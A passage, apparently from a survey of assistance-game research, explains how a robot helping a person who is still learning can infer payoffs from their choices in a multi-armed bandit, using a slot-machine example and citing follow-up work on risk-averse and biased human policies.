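In all these models, an algorithm would do better with a user who already knew what they wanted. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a person who is still learning. The person repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs and sees what each choice earns, while a robot tries to help but sees only the choices. The paper shows, however, that a person who does better alone won't necessarily do better with the robot's help, because some ways of choosing reveal more about the payoffs.

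For example, suppose one slot machine pays out 80% of the time and another 40%. A player who stays with a machine after a win and switches after a loss will spend about three-quarters of their time on the better machine and win 70% of their plays. Another player tries both machines a few times, settles on the better one and wins 80% of plays from then on.

The second player does better alone, but the first is more useful to a robot that knows how they play. Each time the first player stays or switches, the robot can tell whether the last play won, so it can work out both payout rates and recommend the better machine. Once the second player settles on a machine, their choices reveal nothing new. If an unlucky start had led them to the worse machine, their choices would look just as consistent, and the robot would have no reason to intervene.

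The robot can make these inferences only if it has the right model of how the person learns. If it assumed that the first player already knew the payoffs and was choosing noisily between them, it would treat each switch after a loss as a random error and ignore the information in it.

Later work changes what the robot knows or how the person behaves. *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (2021) considers people who avoid risk, and lets the robot see what kinds of reward each option gives so it can learn which the person prefers. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* considers a person whose bias fades while some randomness remains. An algorithm in Cheng and colleagues' model would also work with this person's feedback, as long as the bias faded fast enough.
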